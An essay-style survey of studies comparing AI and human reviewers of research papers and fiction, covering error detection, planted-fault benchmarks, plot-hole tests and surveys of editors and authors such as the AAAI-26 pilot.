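The AI reviewers scored highest on significance, even though the two leading complaints were about severity. Both can be true because the significance score measures only whether fixing a problem would improve the paper. A complaint about severity usually means that the reviewer exaggerated a problem, for instance by treating an ordinary practice as a serious flaw.

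A good average can also include a few bad misjudgments. Suppose a model and a human each make ten correct criticisms. Seven of the model's score 2, two score 1 and one scores 0, for a mean of 1.6. Five of the human's score 2, four score 1 and one scores 0, for a mean of 1.4. The model has the better average because it raised fewer marginal points. But each also made one pointless criticism, and if the human mentions it in passing while the model presents it as a threat to the paper's conclusions, the model will annoy the author more.

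Human reviewers often note small problems as they read through a manuscript, so many of their comments score only 1 for significance. *ReviewBench*, an analysis of 145,021 comments by human reviewers, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and a commercial reviewing system, found that the AI reviews engaged more directly with a paper's major claims. A reviewer who criticizes major claims will score well for significance when the criticism is sound, but will sound alarmist when it isn't.

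These ratings come from a narrow group of papers. All 82 eventually appeared in Nature-family journals, 73 of them in *Nature Communications*, so their faults were ones the authors could repair or the editors could accept. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well AI reviewers recognise a hopeless manuscript. Some of the papers had also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them.

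### Judgments on individual claims

Another way to compare reviewers is to look at how they judge the same results. Booeshaghi, Luebbert and Pachter (2026), in *Science should be machine-readable*, did this with a program called OpenEval for 2,487 papers from eLife, a biology journal that publishes its reviews. Stougiannou (2026) describes the procedure in a commentary of the same name. A language model extracts a paper's claims, groups those that support the same result, and rates each result as supported, unsupported or uncertain. The program then extracts the human reviewers' judgments from the published reviews and compares them with the model's ratings.

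*Rubrics, Not Vibes* (2026), an essay on using AI in peer review, reports that AI and human reviewers agreed on 81% of the results they had both judged and flatly contradicted each other on only 0.7%. In the remaining cases, one side was presumably uncertain. They agreed most often on claims based on data or citations and least often on those based on inference or speculation.

Chance alone would produce much of the 81% agreement if most results count as supported, as seems likely for published biology. A table of the counts would show how often the program and the reviewers doubted the same results.

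OpenEval judged 92.8% of the claims in an average paper, while human reviewers judged 68.1%. Requarth (2026), in *The next unit of science*, finds this gap more intriguing than the agreement between them, because two or three busy academics will never work through a hundred claims systematically. That is true, but reviewers also write mostly about what troubles them, so they probably read and accepted some of the 32% of claims they did not comment on.

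### Finding errors that are known to be real

False proofs and duplicated images are matters of fact, whereas criticisms of method and emphasis leave room for opinion. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a test set of 91 errors from 83 papers. Each error was serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction, and the papers' own authors had acknowledged it. The largest groups were faulty equations or proofs (37), duplicated figures (27) and numbers that did not match between text, tables and figures (18).

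The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the listed errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were on the list. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, but experts who examined a sample of the output found mistakes like those of a student who has misunderstood the material. When Son and colleagues repeated the test, the models seldom found the same error again.

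A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) reused part of the same test set in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, taking the 29 equation and proof errors in 26 mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given each paper once, found 55.2% of the errors. Google's tool, PAT, found 89.7% (26 of 29). It uses the same model but divides each paper into sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones and then merges the reports.

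In one paper on functional analysis, a branch of mathematics, Gemini on its own accepted a false claim, but PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with o3's 21.1%, which exaggerates the progress. The 21.1% covers every kind of error, including duplicated figures, of which o3 found none. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% of errors at least once in four attempts, so a single attempt might have found about a third. The newer test also accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while the original marked answers more strictly. By the time of the newer test, the errors had been public for about a year. The improvement is real but smaller than this comparison suggests, and the PAT results do not include the number of false alarms that came with the 26 errors.

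Authors who tried PAT on their own papers before submitting them provide some evidence on errors that nobody had yet reported. At STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, 11.6% of 124 respondents said PAT had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35.4% of 733 respondents said the same. The number of respondents was less than a fifth of the number of submissions, which exceeded 4,700, and authors whom the tool had helped were perhaps more likely to reply. About 44% of the STOC respondents and 35% of the ICML respondents did not describe its feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

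In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), an economist tested newer models (Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT) and the reviewing service Refine on four published papers whose errors the economist had helped to find or correct. One of the papers, by a Nobel laureate, went uncorrected for over 40 years, until May 2026, which was too late for the models to have learned the correction. A model produced a counterexample that differed from the published one, which suggests reasoning rather than recall. The economist concluded that a competent person working with a leading model can outperform current peer review, but that AI can't yet do the job alone.

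The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI check a few dozen published papers. It reported mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One of these was his own 2023 paper, in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a mistake in the proof of a theorem. He had long been unsure about the calculations in that section. This is a much better record than o3's, although no one knows how many errors the models missed in the other papers.

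AI critique did less well in astrophysics. In November 2026 a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, examined some of those he was qualified to judge. The first alleged error was that a paper had mixed calibration methods when comparing simulated galaxies with observations. Torrey thought the paper was perhaps generous in claiming a match, but that the evidence supported the claim and there was no error. The model's proposed correction relied heavily on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid using by itself. Torrey had co-written a paper disputing the claimed match, so he had no obvious reason to defend it.

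Torrey checked only a few of the 872, and others may be sound. But the contrast with mathematics makes sense, because anyone competent can check a counterexample, whereas deciding whether a calibration is acceptable requires knowing what astronomers have learned to distrust. GPT-5.2 lacked the same sort of knowledge about CERN.

These tests don't show whether AI finds more errors than human referees do. When a referee catches an error, the authors usually fix it before publication, so collections of published errors consist largely of what referees missed. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes that human review detects fewer errors than people commonly assume. A fair comparison would test humans and models on the same papers containing known errors.

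### Planted errors and what they add

Researchers can test error detection by planting the errors themselves. Xi, Rao and Payan (2025), in *FLAWS*, used language models to insert 713 errors that undermine papers' key claims. *K2-Horizon* (2026) argues that planted errors can be ones no author would make, and proposes a mathematics test built from corrections that authors made to their own preprints.

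Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran several leading models and two commercial tools on them. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. This suggests that running several systems is worthwhile, even though AI reviewers repeat one another so much. They tend to choose the same obvious points when each may list only five, but their lists differ more in a full search.

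The gain from each extra system is still limited. If all the errors were equally hard to find, two independent systems that each found 71 would together find about 92, nearly as many as Litvak's whole group. The survey of agent swarms cites a similar result from another setting, where nine AI judges made so many of the same errors that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

Litvak did not count false alarms or test human reviewers, so the 71 can't be compared with a human score. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what that kind of paper should contain and then confirm that the information appears nowhere in the text. The air-quality review failed at the second step when it reported that a correction was missing, although the paper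 included it.

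## Faults in fiction: what AI and human editors find

A fiction editor has to work out what the author intends before deciding what is wrong. If a short story omits what happened to a missing girl, that may not be a fault, because the author may want readers to wonder. By contrast, readers trained in psychology will agree on why it is a fault for a paper in their field to omit how the researchers chose their participants.

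In a developmental edit, the editor considers the whole manuscript and asks whether the characters' choices drive the plot, whether readers know enough at each point to care what happens next, and whether the ending answers a question raised in the opening. Whether something is a fault depends on the book. A chapter about the weather probably makes a thriller too slow, but it may be the best part of a novel about grief. A contradiction between two sentences may be a mistake or an early sign that the narrator is lying.

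### Three rounds of edits on one story

*The Ninch* is a literary short story of about 2,400 words by the Australian writer and editor Rose Michael. A mother describes her sea-loving daughter, hints that the girl may belong to the sea, and finally reveals her own webbed toes. Four human editors worked on the story before the journal *Meanjin* published it. In *Ethics and the use of generative AI in professional editing*, Otmar, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT three successive versions of the story and compared its advice with what the human editors had written. They used the free version of ChatGPT and began each round with the same short request for editorial suggestions on a story meant for a literary journal.

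The first version was a draft that another journal, *Overland*, had rejected. Its fiction editor, Claire Corbett, objected to some quotations about drowning because she thought they created unease that should have come from the narrator. She also found that the narrator's emotions near the end did not fit the situation, and she could not see what decision anyone in the story faced.

ChatGPT identified the main themes and made 12 suggestions, including more description, more dialogue, shorter sentences and paragraphs, more showing and less telling, a new title, and reading the story aloud. Most of this advice would suit almost any story. ChatGPT did not identify the awkward phrases or the passages with too much telling.

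Two of ChatGPT's suggestions concerned the same parts of the story as Corbett's comments but identified different problems. ChatGPT suggested more foreshadowing, while Corbett thought the existing foreshadowing was heavy-handed, so an author who followed ChatGPT's advice could have made Corbett's problem worse. Both criticized the ending, but ChatGPT suggested resolving the daughter's disappearance, while Corbett wanted to understand the narrator. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in reviews of research papers.

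Michael and her co-authors then asked ChatGPT to revise the story as it had suggested. They reported in The Conversation that ChatGPT returned a much shorter text with stock phrases such as "little did I know". The original story hinted that the daughter was a selkie, a seal that takes human form in folklore, but in ChatGPT's version she is an ordinary girl who comes home holding up "a shiny fish".

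Otmar and colleagues thought that ChatGPT ignored the conventions of literary short stories, which often leave things open, when it asked for the ending to be explained. They may have dismissed the request too quickly, because Nicola Redhouse, the editor who read the next draft, also worried that the last line hinted at too much too subtly. Michael reworked it with her and added a final sentence: "I have seen what I wanted to see: her, me, free." ChatGPT had found a real weakness, although its remedy was wrong for this kind of story.

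Redhouse's other edits to the second version were light. She added a few pronouns for clarity and suggested verbs that made the narrator less certain of what she saw. ChatGPT gave nearly the same list as before, and also said that the shifts between past and present tense might confuse readers. Otmar and colleagues checked the tenses and found them all correct.

They also asked ChatGPT to correct only tense, spelling and punctuation. It could handle just 300 to 500 words at a time, but the results looked much like a human copyeditor's tracked changes. ChatGPT also changed Australian spelling to American and inserted small words such as "in" and "of" that slowed sentences meant to be lean.

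By the third round, *Meanjin* had accepted the story. Its freelance editor changed a few words, and the typesetter noticed that a paragraph break might make one character's speech look like another's reply. ChatGPT gave another general list, similar to its earlier ones. It picked out particular scenes when Otmar and colleagues asked about pace, but one of the titles it suggested was the generic "Seaside Solitude".

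The human editors had less to say as the story improved, but ChatGPT's advice hardly changed, so an author could not have used it to tell whether the draft was ready to submit.

The comparison is limited because it covers only one story, and the people judging the advice included the story's author and knew which advice came from the program. Redhouse also knew Michael personally, while ChatGPT received only a one-line request. A longer prompt describing the genre and the author's aims might have produced better suggestions. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the program could not correct 2,400 words at once, while newer models can read a research paper together with its supplementary files and code.

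### Planted faults in very short stories

A much larger study gave up this depth in exchange for numbers. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, started with 326 short stories from public collections, including fables and everyday anecdotes. They made three damaged copies of each, for a total of 1,304 stories:

- For the first copy, a program translated the story into German and back ten times, which introduced odd wording and small changes of meaning.
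- For the second, it swapped two neighbouring sentences.
- For the third, it deleted one sentence.

In one of the stories, a family on holiday asks a stranger to take their photograph. The stranger agrees, and the picture becomes the family's favourite. In the translated copy, "They obliged" became "You hesitated". In the copy with swapped sentences, the picture becomes the family's favourite before the stranger agrees to take it.

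Eight models then gave feedback on every story in response to four prompts, each with and without two worked examples. This produced 83,456 pieces of feedback. Three people rated each of 1,920 pieces, 240 from each model. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Suggestions would improve the story | Addresses the biggest problem | Specific to this story | Repairs the planted fault |
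|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Bloomz 176B | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Bloomz 7B | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Apart from the two Bloomz models, which were already old, the models mostly gave specific and sensible advice. But Rashkin and colleagues conclude that models tend to comment on smaller issues and miss the more important ones.

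The scoring somewhat understates how well the models addressed a story's biggest problem. If a rater saw no big problem, the feedback scored 0 on this measure, the same as if it had missed one. This probably explains part of the low average for undamaged stories, which was 0.49 across all models, compared with 0.71 for the translated copies.

The raters were 64 paid, fluent English speakers who had completed a tutorial and passed a quiz. They were not editors, and they typically spent 82 seconds on each piece of feedback. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.33 on whether feedback addressed the biggest problem and 0.40 on whether the suggestions would help. When a model had called a story perfect, agreement on whether the story was good enough was only 0.15. Even an excellent critic could not have satisfied all three raters every time. The raters also wrote their own comments before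 seeing the model's, but nobody scored those comments, so the study has no human score to compare with GPT-4's 0.76.

#### Missing sentences and false praise

The eight models repaired the translated copies best, with an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.38 for swapped sentences and 0.37 for deleted ones. Every prompt included an instruction to call the text perfect if it had no problems. The models did so for 23% of the originals and 21% of the copies with a sentence missing, so deleting a sentence barely changed how often they approved of a story. Similarly, in Litvak's test on psychology papers, the only errors that every system missed were omissions.

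In fiction, though, a missing sentence may do no harm. When a model called one of these shortened stories perfect, the raters agreed about 42% of the time, compared with 58% for the originals. A reader could spot some planted faults only by comparing the story with the original, which an editor of a new manuscript never has. The score for repairing planted faults is therefore a harsh measure of how well a model criticised the story it received.

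The models' praise was still unreliable. Of the stories Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled perfect, 52% were undamaged, the best result of the eight models. For GPT-4, it was 40%. A quarter of all the stories were undamaged, so labeling stories perfect at random would have scored 25%, and both Bloomz models scored about that.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also praised only 7% of the stories. GPT-4 called 25% of them perfect, which works out to about 40% of the originals and 20% of the damaged copies. GPT-4 calling a story perfect was therefore some evidence that it was undamaged, but not enough for an author to stop revising.

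#### Asking for one problem or for a list

Editors often tell an author which single problem to fix first. Rashkin and colleagues tried to get the models to do this by telling them the text had one problem and asking them to find it. This prompt produced worse results than any other.

| Prompt | Suggestions would improve the story | Addresses the biggest problem |
|---|---|---|
| Find the one problem | 0.58 | 0.44 |
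| One sentence of feedback | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| A list of feedback | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| A list, with types of problem to consider | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Lists have an advantage in the second column, because feedback counted as addressing the biggest problem if any item did. Long reviews of research papers gain coverage in the same way. This advantage cannot explain the results in the first column, where a list earned full marks only if every item was correct. The prompt may also have hurt, since the model was told there was a problem even when the story was an undamaged original.

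A writer given seven suggestions, one of which would fix the story, still needs to know which one it is.

#### Misreading what the author wanted

Rashkin and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort the comments by type. People were more likely than the models to find nothing wrong, and they commented more on spelling, grammar and the order of events. The models commented more on style and on material to add or remove. They also criticised some fables as unrealistic because the animals talked, although talking animals are normal in fables.

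These stories are very different from what an editor normally sees. They average 62 words, according to *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026), which used the collection to train a model to give better feedback. A story that short has almost no pacing and little room for character, so the study mostly tests whether a model notices garbled, missing or out-of-order sentences. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

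### Plot holes

Longer stories allow a different kind of fault, in which a later event contradicts something that the author established pages before. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested how well models find these continuity errors. They treat a story as a set of statements, F, that are true in its world. A statement p in that set is a continuity error if the rest of the story implies that p is false:

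F without p ⟹ not p

The definition also allows for what readers know about the world. If a man dies in chapter two and answers the door in chapter five, that counts as a fault even if the author never stated that dead people don't come back to life.

The definition excludes some faults that editors care about. If a detective's brother disappears after chapter nine, for example, that is an unresolved storyline and not a continuity error, because his disappearance contradicts nothing. The definition also ignores how serious an error is. Ahuja and colleagues mention the philosopher David Lewis's example of Dr Watson, whose war wound is in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories. This contradiction has not noticeably harmed the books.

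To create continuity errors, Ahuja and colleagues divided old published stories into three acts and had GPT-4o list facts from the first. They kept only facts of moderate importance, because negating a trivial fact would change nothing and negating a central one would make the story absurd. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote the story as if one of those facts were false, and the researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. For example, the first act might establish that a miller's son can't swim, while the later acts come from a version in which he can. At least three people checked each result, and a story stayed in the test only if most of them agreed that it contained a real error.

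The main test had 414 stories, half with an error and half without. A second set had 200 longer fairy tales, about half of them with an error. The table shows how often each judge correctly decided whether a story contained an error.

| | Shorter stories (average 731 words) | Longer stories (average 2,703 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 56% |
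| English undergraduates | 76% | not tested |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

On the shorter stories, the best model did as well as nine undergraduates studying English, who read a sample of 50. On the longer ones, the best model did only a little better than guessing. On a stricter score, which also required the model to identify the contradictory sentences, the highest result on the longer stories was 0.53. A program that always answered "no error" would have scored 0.51.

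Length makes the task harder because any sentence might contradict any other. The longer stories had 3.7 times as many words, and so roughly 14 times as many pairs of sentences to compare. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably help. Their reasoning often stayed on one mistaken hypothesis. Nobody tested the students on the longer stories, and they might also have done worse.

The models found more of the errors than the students did, but the errors they reported were less often real. Students overlooked details, probably because they could not keep the whole story in mind. The models took a character's bluff for a contradiction, miscounted who was still alive, and objected to magic in fairy tales. In one story, a character vowed not to try any suit more than once and then tried on several suits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported this as an error, although trying several suits does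 not break the vow.

An author would lose time checking such false alarms. Even when a second model checked its reports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported errors in 14% of the unaltered shorter stories. The figure was 31% for 200 unaltered fairy tales from the collection that supplied the longer stories. Some of those reports may be correct, since folk tales are often loosely plotted.

#### A more systematic search

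A year later, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built a checker for contradictions in stories using o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The checker first searches a story for passages likely to conflict, looking separately at plot and time, characters, setting, factual details, and style. It then compares the passages in pairs, keeps the pairs that contradict each other, and quotes both passages so that a person can verify the problem.

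Li and colleagues ran the checker on stories that about 20 models and writing systems produced from 2,000 prompts. The prompts asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words, though many of the models wrote less. For every 10,000 words, the checker reported an average of 0.11 contradictions in GPT-5's stories, 0.31 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 0.52 in Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Most concerned factual details or the order of events, and they tended to appear around the middle of a story. These figures count only what the checker reported, so a low figure could also mean that it missed some contradictions. The method suits the task because a program can compare every mention of a character's eye colour with every other, while a human reader has to remember them all.

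Li and colleagues designed the checker mainly for stories written by AI, where a contradiction is usually a mistake, whereas human authors more often contradict themselves deliberately. One of the paper's examples of an error is a very shy pupil who suddenly stands up and boasts to the whole class, but in a different story that could be the climax. Another is a lady in Victorian London who takes out an iPhone, which would be fine in a comedy about time travel. Such a checker is useful for listing passages to look at, but someone who understands the book has to decide which ones to change.

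### Novels and screenplays

A novel of 80,000 words is about 30 times as long as the longer stories in the test by Ahuja and colleagues. No sizeable study published by December 2026 has compared AI critiques of whole novels or screenplays with the reports of professional editors or script readers. Current models are far better than those in Ahuja's test and can read much longer texts, but nobody has measured how good their developmental edits of a novel are.

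AI systems that condense a long manuscript before criticising it risk reporting faults that appear only in the summary. Ahuja and colleagues asked several models to summarise fairy tales and then checked the summaries for continuity errors. The checker found errors in 45% of the summaries from even the best-performing model, compared with 31% of the full stories. In one tale, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon gave chase while he was supposed to be asleep. An AI reviewer working from this summary could report a plot hole that the tale does not have. Lost detail had a similar effect in the AI review of the air-pollution paper.

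Film companies have started using AI critiques without waiting for such evidence. They have long paid script readers to write "coverage", a summary and assessment of a screenplay. RightsTech's *Hollywood Script Readers Fear AI* (2025) describes this as possibly the most vulnerable job in film development, and reports that staff at the talent agency WME already use the program ScriptSense to sort submissions. A contributor to The Ankler, who runs a small company, uses AI to cover about 10 scripts a week and estimates that it saves three hours on each, or 1,500 hours a year. That estimate doesn't account for good scripts that the software may have underrated.

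A few people have compared the software with human readers. Variety reported that the Editors Guild, a union that represents story analysts, tested AI against professional readers, though its members have an obvious interest in the outcome. TheWrap tried an AI tool called Quilty on well-known films, including *Barbie* and *Die Hard*, and judged that the humans did better. Famous films make a poor test because their reviews and box-office figures were probably in the model's training data. A better test would use unproduced scripts and not tell the judges which reports came from a machine.

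Story analysts doubt that AI can do the most important part of their job. One analyst interviewed in *What's The Story?*, an article in the Editors Guild's magazine CineMontage, argues that a model trained on existing work can't recognise when something is new. The experiment with *The Ninch* is consistent with this, since ChatGPT kept pushing an unusual story towards a more ordinary one, but a single story and an early model are weak evidence.

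Script Magazine's *Critiquing the Critic*, an opinion piece by a story analyst, argues that people are better judges of tone, humour and emotional impact because they have feelings. This doesn't quite follow, because a model could learn to predict which jokes make people laugh without finding anything funny. Spangher and colleagues have trained models that predict some of readers' preferences in fiction and humour. But a writer whose joke has failed needs more than a prediction. A human reader can point to the line where they stopped laughing, which is direct evidence about at least one member of the audience.

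## How editors, authors and committees rate AI reviews

Researchers also ask journal editors, authors, and the committees that choose papers for conferences to rate whole reviews, because a count of the faults a reviewer finds doesn't show whether the review helped anyone. A review can be right on every point and still make the most important one hard to notice. Nearly all the evidence from these ratings concerns research papers.

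### Journal editors

The most direct test of an editor's opinion comes from the BMJ Group, a publisher of medical journals. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues gave each submission to five models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash) with the same single prompt, and compared their reviews with two human reviews. An experienced editor rated every review on the Review Quality Instrument, a 1999 questionnaire with eight questions, each scored from 1 to 5. The preliminary results cover five submissions, with 25 AI reviews and 10 human ones.

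| Question | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies strengths and weaknesses | 4.12 | 2.70 |
| Useful comments on writing, organisation, tables and figures | 3.72 | 1.80 |
| Constructive | 4.00 | 3.00 |

Alahdab and colleagues report no lead for AI on the other five questions, including how well the reviewer discusses the importance and originality of the research. The gap is widest for comments on writing and presentation, which many referees don't consider part of their job.

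These results reflect one editor's view of five manuscripts. The significance tests treat the 35 reviews as independent, although there were seven for each manuscript. Alahdab and colleagues don't say whether the editor knew which reviews came from models. They planned to extend the study to 200 submissions at four journals, add a second editor and survey the authors, but they do not appear to have published the full results by December 2026.

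A cardiology journal blinded its raters more carefully. For *AI as a peer reviewer* (2026), Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues collected 77 past human reviews of 40 manuscripts and generated 41 new reviews with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all 118 in a single format, removing bullet points, stock openings and other signs of AI writing. Two editors then scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven qualities, without knowing where it came from.

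The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The AI reviews led by most on precision (1.90 against 1.44) and balance (1.88 against 1.42), but did not differ significantly from the human reviews on politeness. The AI scores were so close to the maximum that the scale could hardly distinguish good reviews from excellent ones. Human scores varied more than twice as much, so part of the AI lead probably comes from having fewer bad reviews. The editors may still have recognised some of the AI reviews. Zancanaro and colleagues also did not measure how closely the two editors agreed.

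That study used whatever human reviews the journal had received. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, instead compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had already judged unusually good. The AI review still ranked above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in each area of reviewing. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the judges were an AI model and former journal editors, and that both preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases.

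Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects to both kinds of judge. ChatGPT compared the human reviews with reviews by Claude Opus, and AI models may favor each other's reasoning. The former editors don't have that problem, but Li argues that they could not judge a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as its authors or referees had. This is a serious weakness, because the AI review that wrongly accused the air-pollution paper of ignoring a known bias would look impressive to anyone who had not read the lines where the authors corrected for that bias.

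Some comparisons favour human reviewers. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, in which the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT-4o and Gemini with 324 ophthalmologists on 300 manuscripts and judged the models' comments inadequate and indecisive. The BMJ Group's editor gave high marks to a set of models that included GPT-4o, so the age of the models can't fully explain these results. The journals, prompts and judges also differed.

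### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest set of ratings comes from AAAI's 2026 conference, which gave one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which ran on GPT-5 and finished every review in less than a day. It cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

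The system first converts the PDF into plain text with separate notation for equations and tables, because GPT-5 misread these in early trials when it had only the PDF. It then works through five stages, each of which can draw on the results of earlier ones:

1. Story: what problem the paper addresses, what gap in earlier work it claims to fill, and whether the evidence supports the main argument.
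2. Presentation: whether a researcher could easily follow the paper.
3. Evaluations: whether the datasets, measures, statistics and comparisons support the claims. The model can run code here.
4. Correctness: whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables are right, again with the option of running code.
5. Significance: how the work compares with published research, which the model looks up on the web.

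The model drafts a review from these findings. It then checks the draft against the paper, lists unsupported claims and factual problems, and writes a corrected version. A second model, o4-mini, screened the finished reviews for offensive language, bias and clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

Biswas and colleagues checked 100 of the reviews for invented references, a common fault in AI writing, and found none. They ran the 1,356 citations through a checking program and inspected the ten it flagged. The only mistake they found was a real paper listed under the wrong conference.

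The AI review carried a clear label and gave no score or recommendation. It supplemented at least two human reviews and replaced none. The senior committee members who decided which papers advanced could read it, and authors whose papers passed the first round could reply to it.

### What authors and committee members said

AAAI attached an optional questionnaire to every review, human or AI, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated statements about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria and worse on three. The table shows the eight differences for which Biswas and colleagues give numbers.

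| Criterion | Difference in average rating | Which reviews did better |
|---|---|---|
| Accurately identifies technical errors | 0.67 | AI |
| Raises points the reader had not considered | 0.61 | AI |
| Suggests useful improvements to presentation | 0.54 | AI |
| Suggests useful improvements to research design | 0.49 | AI |
| Is thorough | 0.48 | AI |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 | Human |
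| Avoids making technical errors | 0.22 | Human |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 | Human |

Raters thus judged the AI reviews better at finding errors but also more prone to making them. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study, who checked criticisms one at a time, also found that the models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer.

Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Nearly as many (46.6%) thought it had found concerns a human would have struggled to find. Only 13.8% said the review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. This could be because the AI reviews contained little that mattered to a decision or because committee members gave them little weight, but we can't tell which from the survey.

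In 320 written comments, the most common complaint specific to the pilot was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Others complained about nitpicking and excessive length. The most common praise was for turning criticisms into practical suggestions for revision.

### Who answered the survey

The survey was optional, anonymous and unpaid, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2025), a notice for participants. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the conference had 75,000 authors and 28,000 committee members. Authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. Committee members returned 1,434, so at most about 5% of them responded. People curious about AI were probably more willing to answer, as were people who strongly object to it.

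Different people also rated the two kinds of review:

| | Responses about AI reviews | Responses about human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Committee members | 1,434 | 1,325 |
| Total | 2,009 | 3,825 |

Committee members supplied 71% of the ratings of AI reviews but only 35% of the ratings of human reviews, and authors supplied the rest. Biswas and colleagues pooled the two groups to calculate the overall averages, which can create a false difference between AI and human reviews. For example, if authors gave every review a 0 and committee members gave every review a 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35. If authors were the more generous group, pooling would instead hide part of a real AI lead.

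Biswas and colleagues also analysed the groups separately and found that authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. The mix of respondents therefore can't explain the whole result, but a pooled figure such as 0.67 may not describe either group's opinion.

### Length and good news

Even a complete survey would measure opinions of reviews, and those opinions can be wrong in predictable ways. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) tested this at NeurIPS 2022 in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*. They lengthened ten human reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding content, for example by repeating the summary and copying in the paper's abstract. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers who had not already seen the originals to rate either a short or a padded version.

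The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Padding had its largest effect on whether a review seemed to cover everything it should, raising agreement that it did by 0.83 points on a scale from −2 to 2. On the same scale at AAAI, the AI reviews led by 0.48 points for thoroughness.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that every model it tested wrote substantially more than human reviewers, who averaged 454 words at the conference ICLR and 550 at *Nature Communications*. Length could therefore explain the AI reviews' entire lead on thoroughness at AAAI. It explains their lead on finding technical errors less convincingly, since padding raised scores on the other criteria that Goldberg and colleagues measured by only 0.25 to 0.37 points. AAAI's respondents also complained about the AI reviews' length, which may have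 lowered some of their ratings.

Authors are also biased towards reviewers who like their work. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of ratings in which the same author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The paired reviews were similar in length, and people other than the authors had rated them about equally good. The authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on a 7-point scale.

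This bias may have helped the AI reviews at AAAI, which contained no recommendation, so authors could resent only the human reviewers for recommending rejection. That would fit authors' stronger preference for AI reviews. Disappointment can't be the only cause, though, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

People who rate reviews disagree about as often as people who rate papers. When two of Goldberg's evaluators ranked the same pair of reviews, they chose opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The ratings still carry some information. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which referees reviewed a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, and editors tended to give higher ratings to referees who had reported more of the flaws.

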